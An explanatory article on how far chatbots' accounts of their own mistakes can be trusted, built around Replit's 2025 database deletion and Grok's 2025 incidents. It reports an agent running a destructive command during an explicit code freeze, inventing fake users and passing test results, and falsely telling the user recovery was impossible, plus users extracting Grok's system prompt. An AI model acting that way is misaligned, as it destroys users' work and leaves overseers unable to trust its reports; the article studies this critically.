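# Chatbots' explanations of their own mistakes and agent failures

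## What happens when you ask a chatbot why it made a mistake?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok make mistakes, and newer programs that act on a user's behalf can also delete files or break software. People who notice an error often ask the program why it made it. The program answers within seconds, in the first person, and its answer tends to read like the account of a colleague who remembers the event. News organizations sometimes print such text as testimony. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (January 2026) named Reuters, Newsweek, the Daily Beast and CNBC among the outlets whose headlines announced that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had "apologized" for generating intimate images of minors. Grok produced the apology because a user had asked it to write a heartfelt one.

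How much you can trust a chatbot's explanation of its mistake varies from part to part, depending on what each part is about. A rough idea of how these programs work helps explain why.

### The parts of the system

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it then produces answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training leaves a lot of general knowledge in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Parametric memory and context*, a lesson from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text.

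Information about a particular conversation reaches the model by another route, the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account when it writes its next token. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and puts its size at up to a million tokens, depending on the model. The system prompt, which holds instructions from the developer or operator, comes near the top, followed by the user's messages and the model's replies. The model bases each new reply on all of this text plus the latest message.

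An agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or call other services. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for systems that can act autonomously. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as a delete command and the folder to delete. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, software outside the model carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes either another tool call or a final answer.

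Because separate software runs the commands, it can also keep a log of them and their results outside the model. Nothing the model writes later alters that log. For example, OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default and lets developers read it on a logs page, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. Users may never see it in full. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI gives users summaries but withholds the raw text.

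### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a user has two folders, "drafts" and "drafts_old", and asks an agent to remove the old one. The context window holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call to delete "drafts". Software outside the model runs the command and adds a short success message to the context window. The model then writes that it has removed the old folder. The user finds the wrong folder missing and types, "Why did you do that?"

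The software adds the user's question to the end of the existing text and sends all of it to the model. OpenAI describes the same procedure for developers who manage conversations manually: they add the previous output to the input, then append the next request. The model then continues the text, as it did before. When an assistant in the transcript has deleted the wrong folder and the user asks why, a likely continuation is an explanation, so the model writes one. The faulty tool call, including the wrong folder name, is still in the context window, so the new reply can report it correctly, as could anyone who read the transcript.

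The reasoning that preceded the deletion may be missing. On Anthropic's earlier Opus and Sonnet models and all its Haiku models, the company's servers remove old reasoning when a new user message starts a new turn, so asking about the deletion removes the reasoning the model wrote just before it acted. Anthropic's more recent Opus and Sonnet models keep that reasoning by default. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, models in that family can by default use available reasoning from all earlier turns, while previous models used only reasoning from the current turn.

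Chatbots can lose other information in long sessions. Anthropic offers a feature called compaction, which replaces early parts of a conversation with a summary, and another that clears old tool results. It also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context window fills up. Two users who ask the same question after the same mistake may therefore get answers based on quite different information, and they may not be able to tell from the wording.

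### Five kinds of claim

Imagine that the agent's reply to the user runs to five sentences. They sound alike, but they call for different evidence.

| Sentence in the reply | What it is about | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "I deleted drafts instead of drafts_old." | What was done | The log of commands and results |
| "The files are gone and nothing can bring them back." | The present state of things | A look at the disk and the backups; an attempt to restore |
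| "I took the two folders for duplicates." | The cause | Repeated runs, some with one element changed |
| "I feel terrible about this." | Feeling | No agreed test; the log shows only that the words appeared |
| "From now on I will always ask first." | The future | Later behavior; a saved instruction or changed setting |

When chatbots explain a mistake, they combine claims about what they did with claims about why they did it. If a chatbot says "I skipped the check because I was in a hurry," the log can show whether it skipped the check, but not whether being in a hurry was the reason.

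A chatbot's claims about what it did are the easiest to verify if someone checks the log. The log matters because even a detailed account may describe something that never happened. In *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane opened a new conversation and complained that ChatGPT had urged her startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. ChatGPT apologized and explained that it had relied too heavily on "superficial traits". It responded similarly to a complaint that was not an obvious joke. When Shane falsely told it that it had advised her to plant radishes too late, it said it had used frost timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. These examples show that a chatbot can give a sensible-sounding reason for something it never did, though they are single conversations with one product, and other models may well object to the false premise.

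An agent needs to check the current state of a system before making claims about it. If it deleted a folder of files a few minutes ago, the transcript shows that the command succeeded, but not whether last night's backup contains the folder, unless the agent also checked that. Without that check, "nothing can bring them back" is a guess stated as fact, and a harmful one if the user believes it and stops looking for a copy. The same kind of question arose in 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's database.

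A log shows the order of events but not why the model wrote one folder name instead of the other. Testers can look for evidence of the cause by rerunning the task. Resampling means running the model several times from the same starting point and comparing the results. Ablation means removing one part of the input or system to see whether the behavior changes. In the constructed case, a tester could restore both folders, then run the request twenty times with the original names and twenty times with "drafts_old" renamed to something that looks nothing like "drafts". If the wrong deletions mostly stop after the renaming, the similar names contributed to them.

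xAI reported an investigation along these lines in July 2025, after Grok had produced what the company called undesired responses. In the statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" on Grok's instructions and had traced the behavior to particular lines, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. That is evidence of a kind no sentence from Grok about itself could supply, though outsiders had to take the company's word for the experiments.

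Some causes lie outside the model. When X, Musk's social network, briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, the chatbot gave users conflicting explanations, according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). Musk responded that Grok "doesn't actually know why", according to VICE's *Elon Musk's Grok Got Suspended on Twitter/X*. A model has access to the reason for a platform's decision only if that reason appears in text the model receives.

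There is much less to check when a chatbot describes its feelings about a mistake. Grok's January 2026 apology for an image expressed deep regret. When another user asked for a defiant non-apology about the same image, Grok wrote that it was "just pixels" and that critics should log off. Grok expressed the attitude each user requested, so neither text is good evidence of an attitude behind it. This doesn't prove that language models have no inner states, a question on which philosophers disagree. In *Beyond bullshit*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) ask what a morally serious apology requires. They base their argument about chatbot apologies on the linguistic agency a speaker needs to apologize and the moral agency that makes the apology matter.

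The simplest way to test a chatbot's promise about its future behavior is to wait and see whether it keeps it. Within the same conversation, a promise to ask before deleting something stays in the context window and can influence what the model writes next, but not reliably. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that a chatbot's admission of a mistake is often followed by another error. In a new conversation, the promise is absent unless something carries it over. Some agents have a memory tool that saves notes for later sessions, and the user can check whether those notes include "ask before deleting". A promise about a whole product can be checked by looking for a change by the developer. Some headlines about Grok's apology described the chatbot as "fixing" its safeguards. Techdirt countered them by citing a WIRED review that, days later, counted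 at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various levels of undress from Grok in under five minutes.

### True explanations and plausible ones

The whole five-sentence reply is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an action that the model writes afterward, usually because someone asked. The term refers only to timing, so a post-hoc explanation may be true or false. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. A confabulation is a plausible but false or ungrounded account given without intent to deceive. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison used "hallucinate or confabulate" more loosely, for chatbots that make things up.

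A chatbot's after-the-fact explanation of a mistake can be accurate. If the transcript shows two folder names side by side, "I took the two folders for duplicates" is a reasonable and possibly correct inference. But anyone who read the same transcript could make that inference with the same chance of being right, so a correct explanation does not show that the model observed anything about its own workings.

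Writers have warned about chatbots' explanations of themselves since the early days of ChatGPT. In One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, written before ChatGPT could search the web, Ethan Mollick had a chatbot assign chess ratings to fantasy characters and then asked it to justify the numbers. He judged the justifications plausible nonsense, unconnected to whatever had produced the ratings, and concluded that asking a chatbot to explain itself guarantees a lie. That conclusion is too broad, because an agent with a transcript of its actions in its context window can at least correctly name the folder it deleted. Mollick was also judging a single exchange, and he couldn't compare the justifications with the process that produced the ratings because he couldn't see that process. His warning holds up better for explanations of why a mistake happened, because their fluency doesn't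 help a reader tell a faithful explanation from an invented one.

The best-known warning against asking chatbots about their own mistakes is an article by the technology reporter Benj Edwards, which Ars Technica published in August 2025 and WIRED reprinted. Later that month, in a line that Willison reposted, Edwards called language models "intelligence without agency" and described their output as a voice with no person behind it. Even so, Axios reported that Edwards himself lost his job in 2026 because his story about a rogue agent included quotes that an AI system had invented.

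An account can be true even if no person is behind it. A flight recorder has no human memory, but crash investigators rely on it because the airplane's movements cause the data it stores. By the same test, the sentence about duplicates is evidence of the cause only if the factors that tipped the model toward "drafts" also shape what it later writes about the deletion. Otherwise, the sentence would have been much the same whatever the cause.

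## What did Replit's agent say about the database it deleted, and was it true?

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted the database behind an app that Jason Lemkin was building on the company's platform. Lemkin asked the agent what it had done and why, and posted screenshots of its answers on X. Some were true, but others were false, including a claim that he could not get the data back. People outside the conversation later established enough facts to check several of the answers.

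### From experiment to deletion

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and fund business software. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. According to Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, he began posting about the experiment on July 11 and hoped to have a working app within 30 days. The agent was supposed to build a front end for a database of business contacts. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models.

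Software teams normally keep the production database, which holds live data, separate from the testing database. At the time, Replit used a single database for both, and the agent could change it. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* calls this the project's biggest problem and says the team had never imagined that the two were the same.

Lemkin had told the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a project file, replit.md, also contained instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit offered no setting that would have blocked changes, so the freeze was only text that could influence the agent's next command but not stop it. In posts quoted by Cybernews'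 *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), Lemkin complained that he could not enforce a freeze and that the agent had broken it again seconds after he said so.

On Friday, July 18, Lemkin announced on X that the agent had deleted the entire database. The agent had not volunteered this. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes him as saying that he caught it when batch processing (processing many records in one run) failed and he pushed for an explanation.

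Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces one of Lemkin's questions to the agent: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and listed what it had done. It put the losses at "1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies". When Lemkin asked it to score the severity of its actions, it gave itself 95 out of 100. When he asked why it had happened, its answer included the phrase "panicked instead of thinking".

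The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not bring the data back. He believed this at first, but the data was recoverable. Fortune reports that he recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Both accounts can be right if Lemkin used Replit's restore tool.

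Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed on July 20 that an agent had deleted production data. He called this unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. He wrote that Replit was already rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases, and was working on a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without it changing their code. The company also improved its restore feature and gave the agent access to internal documentation. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin replied to Masad, "Mega improvements - love it!" He kept using Replit, and SaaStr later described more than ten production apps he had built through vibe coding.

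### The admission and the damage

The agent's best-supported statement is that it deleted the data without permission. Masad confirmed the deletion, and Lemkin's instructions ruled out unapproved changes. The agent's "yes" adds little evidence, because Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze.

The agent did supply one detail that was not in that question. In a screenshot that heise quotes, it wrote, "I ran npm run db:push without your permission because I panicked". "npm run" starts a script that the project defines, and a script called "db:push" usually changes the structure of a database to match the code, which can destroy data. The account is plausible, and the agent could have copied the command from the transcript. In his statement, Masad confirmed only the result and did not name the command.

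The record counts are less certain than most reports implied. Tom's Hardware attributes them to the agent. SaaStr later printed the same figures in its own account, including the odd plus sign after 1,196, which suggests that it copied them from the agent's message rather than counting again. It is also unclear how many of the records described real people, because Gil reports that by the fourth day the agent had begun overwriting the company's actual database with fake entries. According to heise, some real data was lost, but nobody has published an independent count of it.

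The agent greatly overstated the damage. According to Fortune, it wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds". Lemkin had been working with it for nine days and estimated that he lost about 100 hours of working time. "Months" could be right only if it included time spent collecting the contacts beforehand, which none of the reports mention. The agent also wrote that the database was "gone" and called the event a catastrophic failure. Lemkin pointed out that the app was a demo, and Fast Company concluded that the episode was not a catastrophic software failure because the data was recovered.

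### The empty database and the panic

The agent said it deleted the database because it saw that the database appeared empty and panicked. A log of the query results could confirm or refute that the database appeared empty. According to heise, the words "the database appears empty" were in the agent's output before its admissions, so the agent probably did not invent this observation after Lemkin questioned it.

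But if the database looked empty before the agent ran "db:push", the query may have checked the wrong place, or the data may already have been missing, in which case the command did not delete it. The published accounts do not establish what happened. SaaStr repeats the agent's order of events, with the panic in quotation marks, but adds no evidence for it.

The agent's claim that it panicked has even less support. The only evidence is that the agent later wrote the word, and models can produce such words for reasons unrelated to what caused the command. An empty query result may well have led the model to run a repair command, as it might lead a human programmer to do. The agent's explanation would then be partly right about the trigger, but this wouldn't show that it was right about the motive.

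Replit's most important fix was to separate the test and live databases. The agent's widely quoted admissions leave out that test and live data had shared a database, which allowed one bad command to reach the live records. With separate databases, the same command would have damaged only test data, although the shared database doesn't explain why the model issued it. A user who took the agent's explanation as complete would have looked for an agent less likely to panic and left the live data exposed.

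### The false rollback claim

In Briefly's *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data*, Lemkin says Replit assured him that "its rollback did not support database rollbacks" and told him that a rollback was impossible in this case because it had destroyed all database versions. According to heise, he was also told that no automatic backups existed.

The agent's general claim about the product was false at the time. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start documentation, which describes a rollback as discarding all changes after a chosen checkpoint, including "any database changes". The documentation says this covers the development environment, but it applied to live data too, because Replit then kept development and live data in the same database. Lemkin could have found the passage himself, and The Stack mocked him for not looking.

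The agent's claim that no version of the data had survived was also false, as the recovery alone proves. Masad also stated that Replit had backups and a "one-click restore" for the entire project. No part of the agent's account was more clearly wrong or could have done Lemkin more harm. SaaStr says the false information nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that, had he known what he later learned, he would have challenged the agent instead of relying on it. Even after the recovery, Athrappully wrote in a July 23 article that the changes could not be rolled back, a few paragraphs above Masad's statement about the restore.

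Masad wrote that the agent made the mistake because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. That would explain why the agent did not know about the feature, but it explains less well why the agent said it had "destroyed all database versions". Missing documentation might lead a model to say that it knows of no way to restore the data, but this was a claim about the agent's own actions, and checking the available checkpoints would have refuted it. Nobody has reported whether the agent checked. If it did not, more documentation would only partly fix the problem.

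### The charge of a cover-up

Lemkin wrote that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion. Whether "lying" is the right word for a language model's false statements is a separate question, but the order of events can show what those statements could have been meant to hide. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) says the agent deleted the database and then fabricated reports and user data to conceal it. Cybernews' headline also says the agent invented 4,000 users after the deletion. The dates other outlets give for Lemkin's posts suggest a different order.

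| Date in July 2025 | What Lemkin reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| By the 13th (day 4) | Invented people, fake reports and a fake algorithm that made the app seem to work | Gil |
| The 16th (day 7) | The agent's statement that it had been "lazy and deceptive" | Gil |
| The 17th (day 8) | Fake data, fake reports and a false statement about a unit test, all covering up bugs | TechTarget |
| The 18th (day 9) | The deletion, and another false claim that unit tests had passed | Athrappully |

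The calendar dates follow TechTarget, which places day 4 on July 13. Gil puts the deletion on day 8 rather than day 9, but agrees that the invented people came first.

The figure of 4,000 also fits the earlier date. Business Insider quoted Lemkin giving it on the podcast 20VC, which posted an episode with him on the afternoon of July 17, the day before he announced the deletion (20VC, 2025). His next episode, *How Do All Providers Deal with Anthropic Dependency Risk* (20VC, 2025), came out on July 24, three days after Cybernews first reported on the 4,000 users. So the invented people Lemkin described were almost certainly in the system before the deletion, and the agent cannot have created them to hide it. It may have invented more data afterward, but there is no mention of any in the July 18 posts that news outlets quoted.

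The phrase "covering up" also referred to earlier faults in the app. In his July 17 post, Lemkin said the agent was covering up "bugs and issues", a serious complaint because fake data can make a broken program look as if it works. The apology letter he had the agent write to Replit's staff concerned earlier faults too. He described it as full of half-truths and as hiding "the worst facts", but Tom's Hardware places it on day 8, before he discovered the deletion. A reader who sees the letter mentioned in an article about the lost database could easily assume that the agent had left the deletion out of it.

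Two parts of the charge remain after this correction. The agent did not report the deletion until Lemkin pressed it, and around the same time it claimed that unit tests, which are small automated checks of parts of a program, had passed when they had not. The agent may have reported false success to hide the damage, but it may also have never run the tests, or run them on a part of the program that did not need the missing records. It had already faked test results the day before, when there was no deletion to conceal. It is unclear from the quoted posts whether the false result of July 18 came before or after the deletion.

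The agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible doesn't fit a cover-up well, although SFist describes it as part of one. Before Lemkin discovered the deletion, the agent's false statements made the project look healthier than it was. After he confronted it, its false statements made the damage look worse than it was. It said that months of work were destroyed, every version was gone and nothing could be recovered. Someone who wants to hide a deletion has little reason to exaggerate it to the person who has just found out. The change fits a model that goes along with whatever the conversation seems to assume, first that the app was working and then that it was ruined, though one case cannot establish that.

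Some reports also relied on the agent's own admissions that it had meant to deceive. In a LinkedIn video that Cybernews quotes, Lemkin said the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". That admission is no better evidence of intent than the agent's claim that it "panicked" is evidence of panic. According to SaaStr's summary of his July 24 podcast appearance, Lemkin himself later said that Claude tries to do what you want the first time you ask, begins to cheat the second time, and makes things up the third. This is one user's impression after ten days, but if it is even roughly right, an admission that came only after repeated pressing deserves the same suspicion as the agent's other answers.

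### What nobody published

Lemkin posted many screenshots, but The Stack notes that he did not post his exact prompts or the entire sequence of events. Replit has not published a full log or the technical postmortem that Masad promised. According to Briefly's *Replit CEO*, Masad spoke to Fast Company, whose article was titled "What really happened when AI agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database". An interview can report Replit's conclusions, but outsiders cannot use it to check the order of commands.

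A log could show whether "db:push" removed the records or ran after they had disappeared, whether the agent ran the tests it reported as passed, and whether it looked for backups before telling Lemkin there were none. Replit would have had to rerun the session, for example with and without the empty query result, to find out why the model chose that command. If the company did so, it has not said what it found.

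## How did Grok explain its own behavior in 2025?

Grok often explains itself in public, whereas Replit's agent gave its account to one user, who chose which screenshots to publish. X users tag Grok in a post, and it often replies with a post of its own, which PolitiFact says is under 450 characters long. Within a day or two of Grok misbehaving in 2025, many users and reporters asked it why. Readers can therefore compare its answers with each other and with what xAI and Elon Musk said.

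xAI also uses Grok's account for company statements, so Grok does not write every post on it. AFP notes that the company's July apology for antisemitic posts appeared there.

### The February instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, a few days after xAI released Grok 3, users turned on its "Think" setting, which shows the model's chain of thought, and asked who spread the most misinformation. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports that Grok wrote in its chain of thought that it had explicit instructions not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk. Another user asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when looking for sources on such a question. eWeek reports that Grok listed several rules, including one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

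Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed on X that the instruction was real. He wrote that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. His confirmation matters because a chatbot asked to print its instructions may make some up. TechCrunch added a little outside evidence by getting Grok to repeat the behavior once, before the chatbot went back to naming Trump.

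The line that Grok printed was more accurate than the summary in its chain of thought. The line told Grok to ignore certain sources, but if TechCrunch describes the chain of thought correctly, Grok summarized it there as a broader ban on mentioning two people. Someone who saw only the chain of thought would have known that an instruction existed but would have been wrong about its content.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved. A system prompt does not normally record who wrote it or why, so Grok had no means of checking these claims, and the public has only Babuschkin's word for them.

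Users could get the line out of Grok partly because xAI did little to stop them. Latin Times (2025) quotes Babuschkin as saying that the company deliberately leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see them. The prompt did include an instruction not to display it, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), and Babuschkin described this as a precaution against including it in answers by accident. A chatbot that followed that instruction more strictly would not have told users anything useful about the change.

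### The May replies about "white genocide"

On May 14, 2025, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, to answers on unrelated subjects. When asked how many times HBO had changed its name, it gave the number and then discussed attacks on South African farms. In a thread about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., it wrote, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real," without being asked about its instructions, according to Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (2025). When other users did ask, Grok said it had been instructed to address the topic. CNBC said in *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) that its reporters got the same kind of reply through several accounts.

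xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's X bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes. That supports Grok's main claim. The statement did not name the person responsible or give the wording of the instruction.

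The fullest version of the wording comes from a conversation shared by Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, in which Grok printed what it called its "verbatim" system prompt. Futurism reports that the text included an instruction to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect it in responses "even if the query is unrelated". Platformer warned readers not to trust this text, because all chatbots make things up, Grok especially.

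The warning is sound for a single answer, but other evidence supports the text that Tufekci received. That text treats "white genocide" as real and the anti-apartheid chant "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated, and Grok's reply in the Kennedy thread makes both claims in almost the same words. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck observed that chatbot output usually varies a lot, whereas Grok kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answers, Cheddar reports. Platformer reports that two other computer scientists had also suspected the system prompt, because editing it is the way to change a chatbot's output very quickly without regard for side effects. Tufekci's text is therefore probably close to the real instruction, though xAI's statement doesn't quote the instruction, so the wording can't be compared.

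By Thursday morning Grok's answer had changed. It told CNBC that it "wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". xAI's statement that evening contradicted this, at least for Wednesday. xAI had most likely removed the line from Grok's prompt by Thursday morning, so it was no longer in the model's context window and Grok's answer was consistent only with its current instructions.

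The same morning, Fortune published a long explanation from Grok that still blamed an "instruction I received from my creators at xAI". Grok could have written this without having read the instruction. Its answer mentioned the HBO post, and Futurism describes a conversation in which Grok cited users' posts and media reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. Much of that coverage quoted what Grok had written on Wednesday. The claim about an instruction was correct, but if Grok took it from the news rather than from its prompt, it was repeating its earlier answers and added no new evidence.

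Grok's explanation was weaker on causes. Nolan and Smith (2025) report in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* that Grok wrote that the instruction "conflicted with my core design" and had overridden its usual focus on relevance. If Tufekci's text is genuine, the replies can be explained without such a conflict, because Grok was following an instruction to bring the view into answers on unrelated subjects.

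When CNN asked a similar question, Grok gave the root cause as "my failure to pivot away from the incorrect topic once I introduced it" and added that AI systems can "anchor" on an initial interpretation. This may describe how some threads continued, but it does not explain why South Africa came up in the first place. The answer, as quoted, does not mention an instruction. A reader who saw only this answer would have blamed a general weakness of chatbots rather than the instruction a person had typed into the prompt.

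According to AFP, when the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who had made the change, it named Musk as "most likely". Musk had publicly promoted similar claims about South Africa, so anyone who followed the news could have made the same guess. xAI did not name the person responsible, and neither that nor Grok's guess establishes whether it was Musk.

### The Holocaust answer and a borrowed explanation

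On May 15, a user asked Grok how many Jews were killed in the Holocaust. Grok gave the figure of six million but said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". When another user asked about this skepticism the next day, Grok blamed "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14, 2025", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025).

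By then xAI had published its statement about an "unauthorized modification", so Grok could have taken its explanation, which used nearly the same wording, from there. That explanation fits the Holocaust answer poorly, because xAI had described a change concerning one political topic, and the remarks about South Africa had stopped within a few hours on Wednesday, a day before Grok questioned the death toll. The same change could still have caused both if it contained more than xAI disclosed or if xAI only partly removed it.

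Grok's other answers do not help settle the question. Futurism (2025) quotes one in which Grok defended the Holocaust reply as "nuanced, not skeptical" and another in which it blamed a "programming error". In the second, Grok also said xAI had attributed the change to a rogue employee, although Platformer notes that the company had not said who was responsible.

It is unclear whether xAI endorsed the explanation. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* says the company attributed the Holocaust reply to the earlier change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) says xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. The reports may disagree because Grok applied the company's explanation for one incident to another, and some reporters then mistook Grok's answer for the company's.

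### The July posts and Grok's remarks on them

Early on Sunday, July 6, a user asked Grok whether there was evidence that Musk had interacted with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok answered as if it were Musk, describing in the first person a short visit to Epstein's New York home. At first it apologized for the slip. Almost a day later the post disappeared, and Grok began telling users that screenshots of it were fabricated. The screenshots were real. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) reports that its writer had a screen recording of the original post.

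Grok supported its denial with a general rule: "I don't respond in first person as Elon." That is normally true, and a model that can no longer find the post has little other evidence to use. Spitfire News saw this as an attempt to rewrite history and blamed the product's administrators. Someone did delete the post, but Grok could have made the denials without being told to lie.

The posts that did xAI the most damage came two days later, on July 8, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and announced "MechaHitler mode activated", a reference to a video-game villain. xAI had recently changed Grok's system prompt. According to *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown* (Tufekci, 2025), one new line said that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon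 Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported another, which instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

Grok's later remarks about the episode conflict. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), it called its use of the name "pure satire", which implies intent. But PolitiFact quotes it describing its posts as an "unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". Musk gave a third explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

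xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day. Its apology later that month, based on the experiments with Grok's instructions, said the root cause was an update to code upstream of the bot. The company described this as "independent of the underlying language model", according to Rizwan (2025), in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?*. If that is right, Grok's reference to an earlier model was wrong, and replacing the model would not by itself have removed the cause.

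### How Grok found its surname

xAI announced a new model, Grok 4, in the same week. On July 13, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted that Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, had answered "Hitler" when he asked for its surname and no other text. Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) reproduces his post. On its face, the answer looks as if the new model had kept the MechaHitler persona.

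xAI gave a different explanation on July 15, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet. The search "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'", and Grok answered from what it found. An earlier version of Grok had produced the name, people had spread it, and the new version read it about a week later as information about itself.

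This is the clearest case of Grok taking a statement about itself from search results, since xAI's account gives each step from the original post to the later answer. xAI had an interest in blaming the web rather than its new model. But outsiders had already seen Grok 4 behave similarly, because its reasoning was partly visible to users. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* describes a user who saw Grok 4 search for its own previously reported stances and then answer "Palestine".

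To fix the problem, xAI instructed Grok that third-party sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about its identity, behavior or preferences, and that it should avoid searching for them. The company later added the words "even when asked". It told Grok to "represent the identity you already know" instead. This rules out a bad source but does not give Grok a better one for anything that happens to it after its training ends.

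xAI's July statement also covered a case in which even an accurate copy of the system prompt would have misled users. Willison and others had noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered a controversial question. Willison asked the model for the relevant instructions, and the text it returned did not mention Musk. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that it was made by xAI, and so it looked up what the company or Musk had said.

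Grok could search for Musk's views without being instructed to. In February, users found the cause of an earlier problem by getting Grok to print its prompt. For the Musk searches, the same method returned a plausible prompt that didn't contain the cause, and a user could easily have concluded that xAI was hiding a line. The visible searches were more informative than the prompt because they showed what the model had done.

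### The August suspension

On August 11, users who visited Grok's account saw X's "account suspended" notice, according to NDTV (2025). Users told Gizmodo (2025) that the suspension lasted less than thirty minutes. Once the account was back, people asked Grok what had happened, and over two days it gave at least six explanations.

| Grok's account | What it wrote | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| There was no suspension | It was "never suspended", and the screenshot was fake and stemmed from a glitch in July | NDTV |
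| It broke hate-speech rules | Its responses were "seen as antisemitic", as in July | NDTV |
| It spoke about Gaza | It had stated that Israel and the US were committing genocide | AFP |
| It quoted crime figures | In French: users had mass-reported it for citing US homicide rates by race | Rizwan |
| The platform made an error | In Portuguese: the cause might be "bugs or mass reports" | Rizwan |
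| Musk censored it | "Musk and xAI are censoring me" | AFP |

Grok's denial that it was suspended is false. Musk acknowledged the suspension on X, as did several of Grok's own replies. The rest of Grok's account is much harder to judge. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason. In another post he wrote, "we even do dumb stuff to ourselves." NDTV reports that he attributed the confusion to misunderstandings inside X and xAI, but does not quote him saying so.

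AFP reported that nobody had provided an official explanation, and X did not immediately answer questions from AFP or Gizmodo. Gizmodo wrote that X had described the cause as "inappropriate posts", but the only statement it quotes with those words is one of Grok's replies, so the article does not independently confirm Grok's account.

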